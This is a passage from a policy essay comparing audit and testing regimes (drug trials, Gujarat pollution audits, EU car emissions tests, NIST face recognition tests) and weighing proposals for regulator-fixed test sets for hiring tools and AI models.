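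Heres and colleagues call this list speculative, because only repeating each trial without the suspect choice could show whether that choice affected the result. They considered most of the choices subtle and saw no intent to mislead. Many trials took their doses from the manufacturer's package insert, so a company could give its rival's drug at too high a dose by following the rival's instructions.

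### Design or publication?

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested these explanations on a larger collection of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole collection, a drug appeared 49% more effective (0.17 standard deviations) when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

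Dosage, trial length, enrollment and the patients' age, sex and initial severity explained little of this difference. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and most of it seems to arise because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. This weakens the case that doses produced the 27 wins, although the data may not capture everything on Heres and colleagues' list, such as whether a drug had already failed to help some of the patients.

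Selective publication would have to be extreme to produce nine wins in ten by itself. If two drugs were equally good and their makers published every win, they would have to withhold eight of every nine losses. The wording of the abstracts probably explains part of the rest, because Heres and colleagues rated abstracts, while Oostrom compared the same standard outcomes in every trial.

Across medicine, the association with funding is weaker. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favorable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favorable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsored studies differed from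 others.

These ratios don't measure bias alone. Oostrom found that companies tend to test more effective drugs and to pick weaker ones for comparison, and only the second practice is a reason to distrust the result. A high success rate is also weak evidence of bias by itself. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of heavily cited trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But companies presumably pay for large trials when they expect to succeed, and successful trials may attract more citations.

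The Cochrane reviewers also compared the quality of the studies' methods. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard measures, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who receives which drug. A reader who checked only for sloppy methods would therefore miss the problem. The same is probably true of AI benchmarks, where a developer can run every test correctly and still choose tests, or settings for a rival's model, that favor its own.

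Testing a rival's model in a poor setup is much like testing a rival's drug at the wrong dose. In Parupudi's experiments, the setup gave the most room to distort a comparison. For drug trials, Heres and colleagues suggested asking the competitor to propose the dose and schedule for its own drug. An AI developer could likewise ask a rival for recommended settings, or use the rival's published ones.

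Running another AI benchmark, however, usually costs a tiny fraction of the $35 million that a late-stage drug trial costs on average, according to Oostrom. Few drug companies can run a hundred trials and publish the best, so AI developers have many more results to choose from. Cheap tests also help readers, because outsiders can rerun a comparison between two available models in days, while a doctor who doubts a drug trial may wait years for the next one.

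Medicine has had some success against selective publication. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance as a condition of publication. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterward, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Attitudes and reporting rules were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Registration also gives readers a list of planned tests, including any that were never reported, which they lack for most AI evaluations.

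### Who picks the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some randomly chosen factories, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

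The sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions, mostly textile factories. For 233 of them, over two years, the experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees (about $900), it was high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
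- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, under which plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. That was often less than the cost of collecting and analyzing the samples, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them. Late in the second year, the engineers took repeat readings at some of these plants too. The results for airborne particles were striking:

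| Readings at plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Auditors apparently invented readings that were within the limit by an unremarkable margin. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The reforms cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

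Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm under the two systems. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The old system's incentives were therefore at least part of the problem, and the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the program.

The plants with the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. This estimate depends somewhat on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which were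 severe mainly for plants far above the limits.

The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and an auditor who needs the factory's business next year still gains from a reputation for leniency.

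The experiment changed who chose the auditor but not the test distribution. The rules already fixed which pollutants to measure and how, and auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance. A plant could therefore turn on its filters for the day, and even an honest auditor would then report that it was clean.

Auditors' readings were about 0.30 standard deviations below the unannounced repeat measurements under the old system and about 0.09 below under the new one. If auditors under the new system never overstated pollution, preparing for visits probably lowered readings by no more than this remaining gap, though the estimate is imprecise. Preparing for an announced visit therefore seems to have been a smaller problem in Gujarat than dishonest auditors.

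In New York's hiring audits, the order could easily be reversed. Random assignment and a fixed fee would reduce an auditor's incentive to pick favorable rows for a client, which one auditor described as very easy to do. But if the employer hands over only its best quarter, an honest auditor would typically calculate a ratio of about 0.89 in the earlier example, where the true ratio was 0.75. A second honest auditor using the same file would get the same result. To catch the selection, the second auditor would need access to all of the employer's records, as the engineers in Gujarat had to the factory's chimney.

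AI models are easier to check than factories in one way, because an evaluator with access can rerun the same items on the same version. The effect on pollution is harder to generalize to AI. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory's electricity cut off, and did so at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, while Local Law 144 has no penalty for a low impact ratio. More honest audits under that law might give applicants better information without changing employers' behavior.

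### A public test that carmakers could prepare for

European regulators limit carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, as measured in a standard laboratory test. Carmakers therefore don't choose the test distribution, but they know it in advance. Until 2017 the test was the New European Driving Cycle, in which a car on rollers followed a fixed sequence of gentle accelerations and steady speeds.

Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, have for years compared cars' official values with their fuel use on the road, mostly using figures that drivers enter on the German website Spritmonitor. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that new cars emitted 4% more CO2 than their official values in 2001 and about 37% more in 2016. Drivers who log their fuel use aren't typical, but a constant difference from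 other drivers wouldn't make the gap grow.

Official progress was misleading because the gap between official and road emissions grew. A gap that stayed at 4% would have done little harm, because regulators could have corrected for it. According to the ICCT (2024), the average official value for new combustion and hybrid cars fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometer between 2009 and 2022, with newer results converted to the old scale. Estimated road emissions fell from 172 to 162, a drop of about 10 grams compared with the official 28.

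Part of the growth came from carmakers engineering cars for the test. They could legally fit a test car with low-resistance tires, for example. A system that switches the engine off at stops also saves more fuel in a test with a lot of idling than on a motorway. Volkswagen broke the law by using software that recognized an official test and reduced its diesel cars' pollution mainly during it.

In September 2017 the EU began introducing a new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), meant to be closer to real driving. New models also had to pass tests on public roads with portable instruments, but these limit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, not carbon dioxide. To check carbon dioxide, the European Commission uses national authorities' tests of cars already in use and data from meters that have recorded new cars' actual fuel use since 2021.

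The meters let regulators observe the deployment distribution unusually directly. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported that the Commission's first official results, for cars registered in 2021, put road emissions 23.7% above the official value for petrol cars and 18.1% above it for diesels. Díaz and colleagues used later meter data and their own method, and found a gap of 18% for combustion cars and ordinary hybrids registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023.

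The new test is clearly better than the old one, but the gap may be growing again. The rise of one percentage point in two years is small and could be due to which cars were sampled. Much of the meter data is collected when cars are serviced, if the owner consents, and it covered only 13% of the 2023 cars, compared with 41% of the 2021 ones. Spritmonitor shows a lower gap of 11% to 12%, but it has also been rising. The newest official dataset, which covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024 according to the European Environment Agency, should help to settle whether the gap is growing.

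Plug-in hybrids are much worse, with road emissions in 2023 about five times the official value. The main cause is the utility factor, the share of driving the official formula assumes is electric. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometer on its engine and nothing from the tailpipe on its battery. If the formula assumes 85% electric driving, the official value is 22.5 grams. If owners drive electrically only 25% of the time, the real figure is 112.5 grams, five times as much, even though the laboratory measured both modes correctly.

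Almost all of the error here is R(Q) − R(P), the error from testing on the wrong mix. A regulation set that mix, which shows that even an authority with no product to sell can choose a test distribution that makes the product look better than it is.

Correcting the formula has been slow. The EU adjusted it in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). A more realistic formula makes carmakers' emissions targets harder to meet. When an official test has been in use for years, companies have already built their products and plans around its mistakes.

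AI developers can adapt to a public test much faster than carmakers can. The gap under the old driving cycle took 15 years to reach 37%, whereas a model can be trained on published test questions within months, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Test questions are also much quicker to replace than a driving cycle, so a fixed AI test need not stay in use as long.

The fuel meter is harder to copy. AI companies have usage logs, but the logs don't record whether an answer was right or harmful. Someone has to judge that, which involves many of the same choices as designing a test. Logs also contain private conversations, which are more sensitive than fuel readings. The comparison is closer for hiring tools, since an employer's records normally show which applicants the tool moved forward.

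### Test images that developers never see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on government photographs that the developers never receive. Developers from any country can take part for free. They send NIST a compiled program that follows a standard interface, and NIST runs it on its own computers. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name and limits how often each developer may submit.

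This arrangement removes several choices that the audited party often has elsewhere. The developer can't pick the photographs or drop a group of people from the results. It can't give a competitor bad settings, because each developer submits its own program. It can still try many versions privately and submit only the best, but it has to choose that version using other images, so it can't pick one that scored well on NIST's photographs by luck.

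NIST's best-known findings on differences between groups are in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, a 2019 report by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images of more than eight million people. The images were police mugshots and photographs from border crossings and applications for visas and immigration benefits.

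The largest differences were in false positives, where the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. Rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false positives than men. Differences in false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, were much smaller.

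The pattern varied by developer. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, although the study wasn't designed to find causes. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching large databases showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A buyer could use these differences between algorithms to choose a product, whereas a general statement that face recognition is biased wouldn't help.

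A single overall error rate could have hidden all this, especially if most of the test comparisons came from a group with few false positives. The false positive rate also depends on how the test pairs people. Software can easily distinguish a young woman from an old man, so random pairs produce few false positives. NIST also paired people of the same sex, similar age and same region of origin, which is harder for the software and closer to what happens when someone borrows a lookalike's passport. A vendor that wanted to report a low false positive rate would have good reason to prefer random pairs.

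NIST's results are less informative about the software as police and companies use it. Most of the photographs in the 2019 study showed people facing a camera in an official setting. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a search that began with a grainy image from a shop's security camera. The Michigan State Police had run the search on a system that used algorithms from two companies whose software NIST had tested. Results on mugshots and visa photographs couldn't show how well the algorithms would do on that image, or how much an officer would trust a suggested match.

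NIST tests algorithms rather than the complete systems that police departments use. The customer decides how similar two faces must be to count as a match, how many candidates the software shows, and who reviews them. A developer may also submit a prototype that differs from the product it sells. Official testing doesn't by itself end selection by the companies, because taking part is voluntary. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, didn't submit its software for the 2019 study.

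Handing over the program would be the hardest part to repeat with the largest AI models. A face recognition algorithm can run on an evaluator's ordinary servers, but a leading language model needs far more computing power, and its weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets. Outside evaluators therefore usually send their questions to the developer's systems, as ARC Prize does, and have to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

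Face recognition also has a definite right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Mathematics problems and some software tasks can give AI evaluators the same certainty, but this is much less true of a conversation about a medical worry or a request that might be dangerous. A government agency could keep its questions secret in those cases and still face reasonable objections to how it graded the answers.

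## Proposals for test sets fixed by a regulator

A public authority can take all or part of the choice of test distribution away from the audited party. NIST, for example, takes all of it in face recognition. An authority can publish a standard test or keep one hidden. It can set a rule for drawing cases from a company's own records, or require every company to reweight its results to the same standard population. It can also let the company choose the distribution but require it to register its test plans and report every test run.

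### A published standard test

The authority writes and publishes the test items, scoring rule and test setup. Each company runs the test on its own system and posts the score, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. The company no longer chooses the benchmark, comparison group or cut-off. The design is also cheap because the authority writes the items once.

When a regulator publishes a fixed test set, the company knows every item in advance. If a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly without having seen them, but has memorized the answers to 30% of them, it will score 79%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because published questions easily end up in training data collected from the web. The company also still decides which version of its system to test.

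For hiring tools, the test could be a standard file of applications that every vendor's software scores. This would suit software that reads résumés, but a vendor that screens people with games or video interviews would need a different file. The authority would also have to choose the imaginary applicants' characteristics. In the earlier example of a tool that penalizes career gaps, giving men and women equal gaps hid the disparity. If the authority made the same mistake, it would affect the test results for every employer.

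### A hidden test set

With a hidden test set, the authority keeps the items secret. The company hands over its system or gives the authority remote access to it, and the authority runs the test and publishes the result. The company loses control of the items, the setup and the decision to publish. It can still practice on similar questions, choose which version to submit and, if the test is voluntary, decline to take part.

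The best-known example for language models comes from an industry consortium, MLCommons, not a regulator. The first full version of its AILuminate safety benchmark, released in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Developers could practice on half the prompts, and MLCommons kept the other half for official tests. It grades models largely by comparing them with reference models, which someone still has to choose.

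The main expense is writing new items, because each test reveals some of the hidden items to the developer. Suppose the authority has 5,000 items and draws 500 at random for each test. A developer that saved the questions sent to its servers would have about 34% of the set after four tests. If it trained on them, a model that would otherwise score 70% would score about 80% on the next test.

The test set also has to be large, to limit how much a developer can gain by luck from submitting many versions. If ten versions all have a true score of 80%, the highest measured score could be about 6 points too high on average with 100 items, but at most about 2 points too high with 1,000.

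### A rule for drawing cases from the company's records

An authority can also specify which real cases a test must include. For a hiring tool, the rule might cover everyone who applied for a New York job in the last calendar year, counting each person once. The employer exports all the matching records, and the auditor calculates the ratios. The authority then checks some of the records against the employer's systems.

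In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) propose requiring Local Law 144 audits to use only historical data from the last 12 months and to include data from hiring relevant to New York City. The population breakdowns in some published audits had made them suspect that the data came from elsewhere. Both work for Eticas, an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law.

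The 12-month rule would remove much of the benefit of choosing a favorable period. In the earlier example, a tool with a true ratio of 0.75 had about an 80% chance of reaching 0.8 in at least one of four quarters. If the employer has to use the whole year, the chance falls to about 22%. The employer could still gain a little by timing the audit, unless the closing date were also fixed.

The location rule is weaker as worded, because an employer could satisfy it by including a few New York records in a national file. A stricter version would require employers to report the local results separately.

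Neither rule settles what counts as an application or what the employer does about applicants whose race or sex it doesn't know. An employer could also leave records out of the export. To deter this, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want regulators to re-evaluate a small percentage of audited systems in depth, running each one together with its developer and auditor. If the regulator checked 5% of audits each year, an employer that cheated for five years would have about a 23% chance of being checked at least once. The penalty would therefore have to be large compared with the gain from cheating.

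### How many applicants an audit needs

A rule that restricts the data also makes the result less precise. If two groups of n people have selection rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the logarithm of the impact ratio is approximately

√[(1 − p₁)/(n p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n p₂)]

With rates of 50% and 40% and 400 people per group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is 0.079. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the logarithmic scale, so its limits are the ratio of 0.8 divided and multiplied by about 1.17.

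| People in each group | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 400 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 3,800 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

Even with 400 people in each group, the employer can't tell a serious disparity from a small one. Reducing the margin of error to about 5% takes roughly 3,800 people per group, and few employers have that many applicants of every race and sex in a year.

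Suppose an employer has 800 local applicants in a year whose race and sex match the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino give for New York. About 126 would be White women and 73 would be Black men. If the tool selected 50% of the White women and 40% of the Black men, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the Black men's selection rate to the White women's would run from 0.57 to 1.11. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up about 0.04% of the city, so the employer would probably have no applicants from that group.

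This makes it hard to combine the 12-month rule with another Eticas proposal, abolishing the 2% exclusion. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reasonably object that the exclusion omits groups that are often the most vulnerable to bias, but for most employers, abolishing it would only add ratios based on a handful of people. The city could instead collect the counts from all employers and publish combined results for small groups. With 500 employers like the one above, it would have about 160 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants. The combined results could reveal a general problem, but not which employer was responsible.

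To make small groups larger, the rule could automatically extend the period the data covers. An employer with fewer than a set number of applicants in a group would use two years of data, then three if the group was still too small. The extension should depend only on the number of applicants, because an employer that could extend the period after seeing a bad ratio would again be choosing its own test data.

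### Reweighting to a standard population

Another approach keeps each company's data but changes how much each part counts. The regulator publishes a standard mix, such as the share of applications for each type of job. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate for each job type, then averages these rates using the standard shares instead of the group's own to get the group's standardized rate. Epidemiologists adjust death rates for age in the same way to compare towns with older and younger populations.

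In the earlier example, a tool treated men and women equally in two jobs, but pooling the jobs gave women a ratio of 0.6. If each job gets half the weight, men and women both have a standardized rate of 40%, and the ratio is 1.0. In the opposite example, where pooling hid a ratio of 0.75 in both jobs, the standardized rates are 40% and 30%, which gives a ratio of 0.75.

The employer can no longer improve its result by adding applications for a favorable type of job. It can still choose favorable records within each type, or classify a job differently. The standard mix also leaves out any effect of the employer's recruiting on who applies for which job, so the audit should report the unadjusted ratio too.

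Reweighting makes a result less precise when a company's mix differs greatly from the standard one. If 360 of an employer's 400 applicants apply for one type of job and 40 for another, and the standard gives each type half the weight, the result is only about as precise as one from 144 applicants split evenly between the two types. If nobody applied for the second type, reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

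Galdon Clavell and González Sendino already use census data in audits to show clients how closely their hires resemble the city's population. This differs from reweighting, and residents are a poor stand-in for applicants, since a hospital hiring nurses will get mostly female applicants whatever its screening tool does.

For AI models, the regulator could set the weight of each subject or task. If it based the weights on developers' usage logs, it would need to check the logs. Otherwise, a developer could regain some control over the weights by reporting usage shares that favor its model.

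### Registering plans and reporting every run

The last design lets the audited party choose its own test. Before seeing any results, the party registers the data, test setup and metric with the authority. It must then report every run, including abandoned ones. Readers can still object to the test, but they no longer have to guess how many results the party left out. This design also requires the least work from the authority, which writes no items and runs no tests.

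A company can still try several tests privately and then register the one it likes best. An evaluator with access to a developer's computing logs might find unregistered runs, but calculating an impact ratio takes only a spreadsheet and may leave no trace. Registration therefore works best before the data exist. For example, an employer could file a plan in December for auditing the following year's applications.

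The authority would also have to define what counts as a run. Developers test their models constantly during training, and a list of every result would be useless to most readers. The duty could cover only tests of versions that a developer considers releasing, plus any other test that it mentions in public.

Most of the ten recommendations that Gerchick and colleagues made after studying New York's audits concern disclosure. Under these recommendations, the enforcement agency would keep every audit in a central repository, and employers would keep old reports online. Each report would give the tool's version number, state the period the data cover, and explain how the auditor collected, combined and filtered the data. Auditors would measure disparities across the whole distribution of scores, not just at the median, and would calculate selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex.

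Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register a compliant audit with the agency before using a tool. This would make it easier to spot employers without an audit, but it wouldn't reveal that an employer had tried data from three periods before choosing one, because the register would contain only finished audits. They recommend that the law give clear guidance to ensure that audit data are robust and representative, but they don't propose a particular period or place. They acknowledge that many of their recommendations would be hard to carry out and that even adopting all ten would probably not make audits effective.

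### What current rules and bills fix

Most of the main rules and bills on AI evaluation leave the test items to the company or to an evaluator it hires.

| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the test content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer, vendor and auditor, using the city's metric | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developer, though the European Commission can run its own evaluation | In force |
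| China's standard for generative AI | Developer, within official categories and quotas | In use |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Voluntary |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal government | Voluntary |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Company and the auditor it hires | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluator, with federal approval | Bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | US Department of Energy | Bill |

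Among the rules in force, China's standard comes closest to fixing the test set, but it sets quotas for the questions rather than the questions themselves. Regulators use it when they decide whether to approve public chatbots. In the 2024 version, each provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 official risks, with a minimum number for each. A test draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider can still choose how hard the questions are. If its model answers 98% of easy questions acceptably and 60% of hard ones, it will pass as long as hard questions make up no more than about 21% of the test.

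The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't list any tests. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, adds that outside evaluators should normally take part, though the developer still has a lot of influence over what they test. The Act also allows the European Commission to demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through appointed experts. The Commission could therefore use a hidden test set, although the law doesn't require it to create one. Its power to enforce the rules for these models began in August 2026.

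The White House accord concerns controls more than test results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them as well. An independent board committee would oversee these measures. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding.

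In December the six signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will assess those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI considers its agreements with four outside assessors part of carrying out the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. A company could then meet the hiring deadline with assessors whose scope it negotiated itself.

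The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a government license for organizations that want to verify AI developers' safety measures. An applicant would submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find every part of the plan adequate before granting a license. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill doesn't specify whether these would include any particular test.

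Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain one of these organizations. The verifier would have access to unredacted material at any time, according to the official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Smaller companies that still count as large developers would set their own risk thresholds and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety framework. The auditor might find that a company fully complies with its framework even if the framework relies on the wrong tests.

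Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which the House referred to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that, at the end of September, Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation and Trump opposed a federal law.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is the proposal closest to a compulsory hidden test. It would create a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced systems, partly with classified methods, and would bar developers from releasing a system unless they take part. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their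 AI legislation.

Under a voluntary framework that Trump created by executive order in June, the government can take up to a month to check a leading AI model for dangers to national security before the developer releases it, Newsday (2026) reported. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards organization that would test models before deployment. The talks grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded by them.

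### Leaks, aging tests and poor fit

Critics of fixed tests often point out that developers will train on them. This is a strong objection to a published test but a weaker one to a hidden test with fresh items. Some leakage is also tolerable if the regulator can detect it. For example, the regulator could write 1,000 items and publish a random half, so that the public and hidden halves differ in difficulty only by chance. If a model then scored 85% on the public half and 80% on the hidden half, the gap would be slightly larger than chance would normally produce. A ten-point gap would be hard to explain without some exposure to the public items.

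This check won't detect every kind of preparation. For example, a developer can train on thousands of questions similar to the hidden ones. If the training questions cover the subject well, the model may get better at the subject, but if they match only the test's format, the score will rise more than the model's usefulness does.

Fixed tests of AI models can also become obsolete quickly, and one that seems demanding when officials propose it could be nearly useless by the time it takes effect. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The best official score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days to write its first rules.

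A regulation can fix the procedure for making a test instead of the test items themselves. For example, it could require new items every quarter, written to a public specification by people with no stake in the result. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires verifiers to explain how their methods will keep pace with new models, and it lets the government revoke a license when those methods become obsolete. Hiring audits have less need for such updates, because better software doesn't make an impact ratio easier to achieve.

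A standard test may also not suit anyone's actual use. A hospital buying a medical assistant may care little about a general score, and an employer of truck drivers learns little from a test on office job applications. Buyers can run or request a second test suited to their purpose. They may still want the standard test, because they can't compare rival products if each company tests only on tasks that suit its own. In hiring, a regulator can avoid most of the mismatch with actual use by setting a rule for drawing test cases from the employer's own records.

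### Privacy, expertise and power

A hiring audit doesn't need to publish applicants' records, which employers and vendors worry about handing over, and the records may not even have to leave the employer. An auditor can work on the employer's systems and send the authority only the number of applicants and selections in each group. With 14 combinations of race and sex, that is 28 numbers. Very small groups can still reveal individual outcomes, so the authority would need to combine or withhold some counts. Unless it also inspected the records occasionally, it would have to trust the employer's totals.

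The need for secrecy can also justify giving a regulator more control. A government laboratory with secure facilities can hold dangerous questions about biological weapons more safely than a company that publishes a benchmark. In this case, a hidden test could be safer and more informative than the tests developers now report.

Governments may lack the staff to write good tests of advanced AI, and companies can offer people with the necessary skills much higher salaries. A regulator can hire outside specialists to write the test items and still decide what to measure. Licensing verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, reduces the government's work further but makes it depend on evaluators whose customers are the companies they evaluate.

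Some evaluators want rules for their own profession. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance services, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord leaves open who audits the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, makes the related point that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers could profit from stricter entry rules, but they are right that a company can pick the least demanding auditor when auditors are unregulated.

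The same thing could happen with licensed auditors. Suppose three verifiers use different approved methods, and each has a 60% chance of finding no serious problem with a particular model. If the results are independent and the developer can find out in advance which verifier will be satisfied, its chance of a clean report rises to about 94%. The FRONTIER Act counters this by putting a verifier's license at risk if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Assigning verifiers at random, as in Gujarat's pollution audits, would remove the developer's choice more directly.

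If a single regulator set the tests, companies could not shop for favorable ones, but the regulator's mistakes would affect every company. If five independent evaluators each misjudged a model's score by a typical 5 points, their average would be off by only about 2. With a single regulator, the typical error would remain 5 points. Official mistakes can also be slow to correct, as with the EU's formula for plug-in hybrids.

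Whoever sets the test also decides what counts as a harm. The first category in China's standard covers violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to undermine the state, so a model can fail a government safety test by discussing politics freely. Governments elsewhere could use a secret test to punish a company for reasons largely unrelated to safety, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

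The authority can keep its current test items secret and still publish its categories, scoring rules, sample questions and retired items. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework behind his June order and objected to a confidential review process. The authority could also let developers challenge individual items before an independent panel, and let anyone publish a competing test.

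### Combining the designs

Each design fails in a different way, so a mixture would probably work better than any one of them. For AI models, the regulator could publish a fixed core of test items and add a hidden set that changes every few months. The core would let readers compare models over time and let outsiders check the scoring. The hidden items would show whether familiarity with the core had raised a model's score. If the best models all scored near 100% on the core, the regulator would replace it with a harder one.

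The developer could also report results on a test of its own, labeled as its own choice and kept out of the official score. A company selling a legal assistant, for example, might add a test on contracts. Without this separation, a developer that scored 70% on the official test and 95% on its own could average the two and advertise 82.5%. Some companies would still advertise the 95%, and journalists might repeat it, but readers could look up the official result.

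Test setups could follow the same pattern. The authority would run every model in a standard setup, and the developer could propose another that made better use of the model's features. For a test of usefulness, the authority would publish both results, as ARC Prize now does. For a test of dangerous abilities, it should base its decision on the higher result, so that the developer's setup could not make the model look safer than it did in the standard one.

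In New York, the fixed part of an audit could cover every local application from the last calendar year, counted by person, and report ratios at several cut-offs. The city would extend the period by formula for small employers and check a random sample of files each year. Employers could add pooled data or results for a different period, labeled as their own choice. A company with an official ratio of 0.67 could still publish its pooled ratio of 0.94 and argue that the official ratio was based on too few applicants. With 200 men and 200 women, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval for the official ratio would run from 0.47 to 0.94, so the argument would be worth considering.

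This arrangement would need little new technology, but the city would have to take on more work by collecting the audits, settling disputes over who counts as an applicant and employing people who can find records that an employer left out. The FRONTIER Act might allow a similar arrangement for AI models, because the minimum requirements for verifiers could include a common set of tests, to which each verifier would add its own. But the officials writing those requirements could instead approve each verifier's plan without prescribing any tests.
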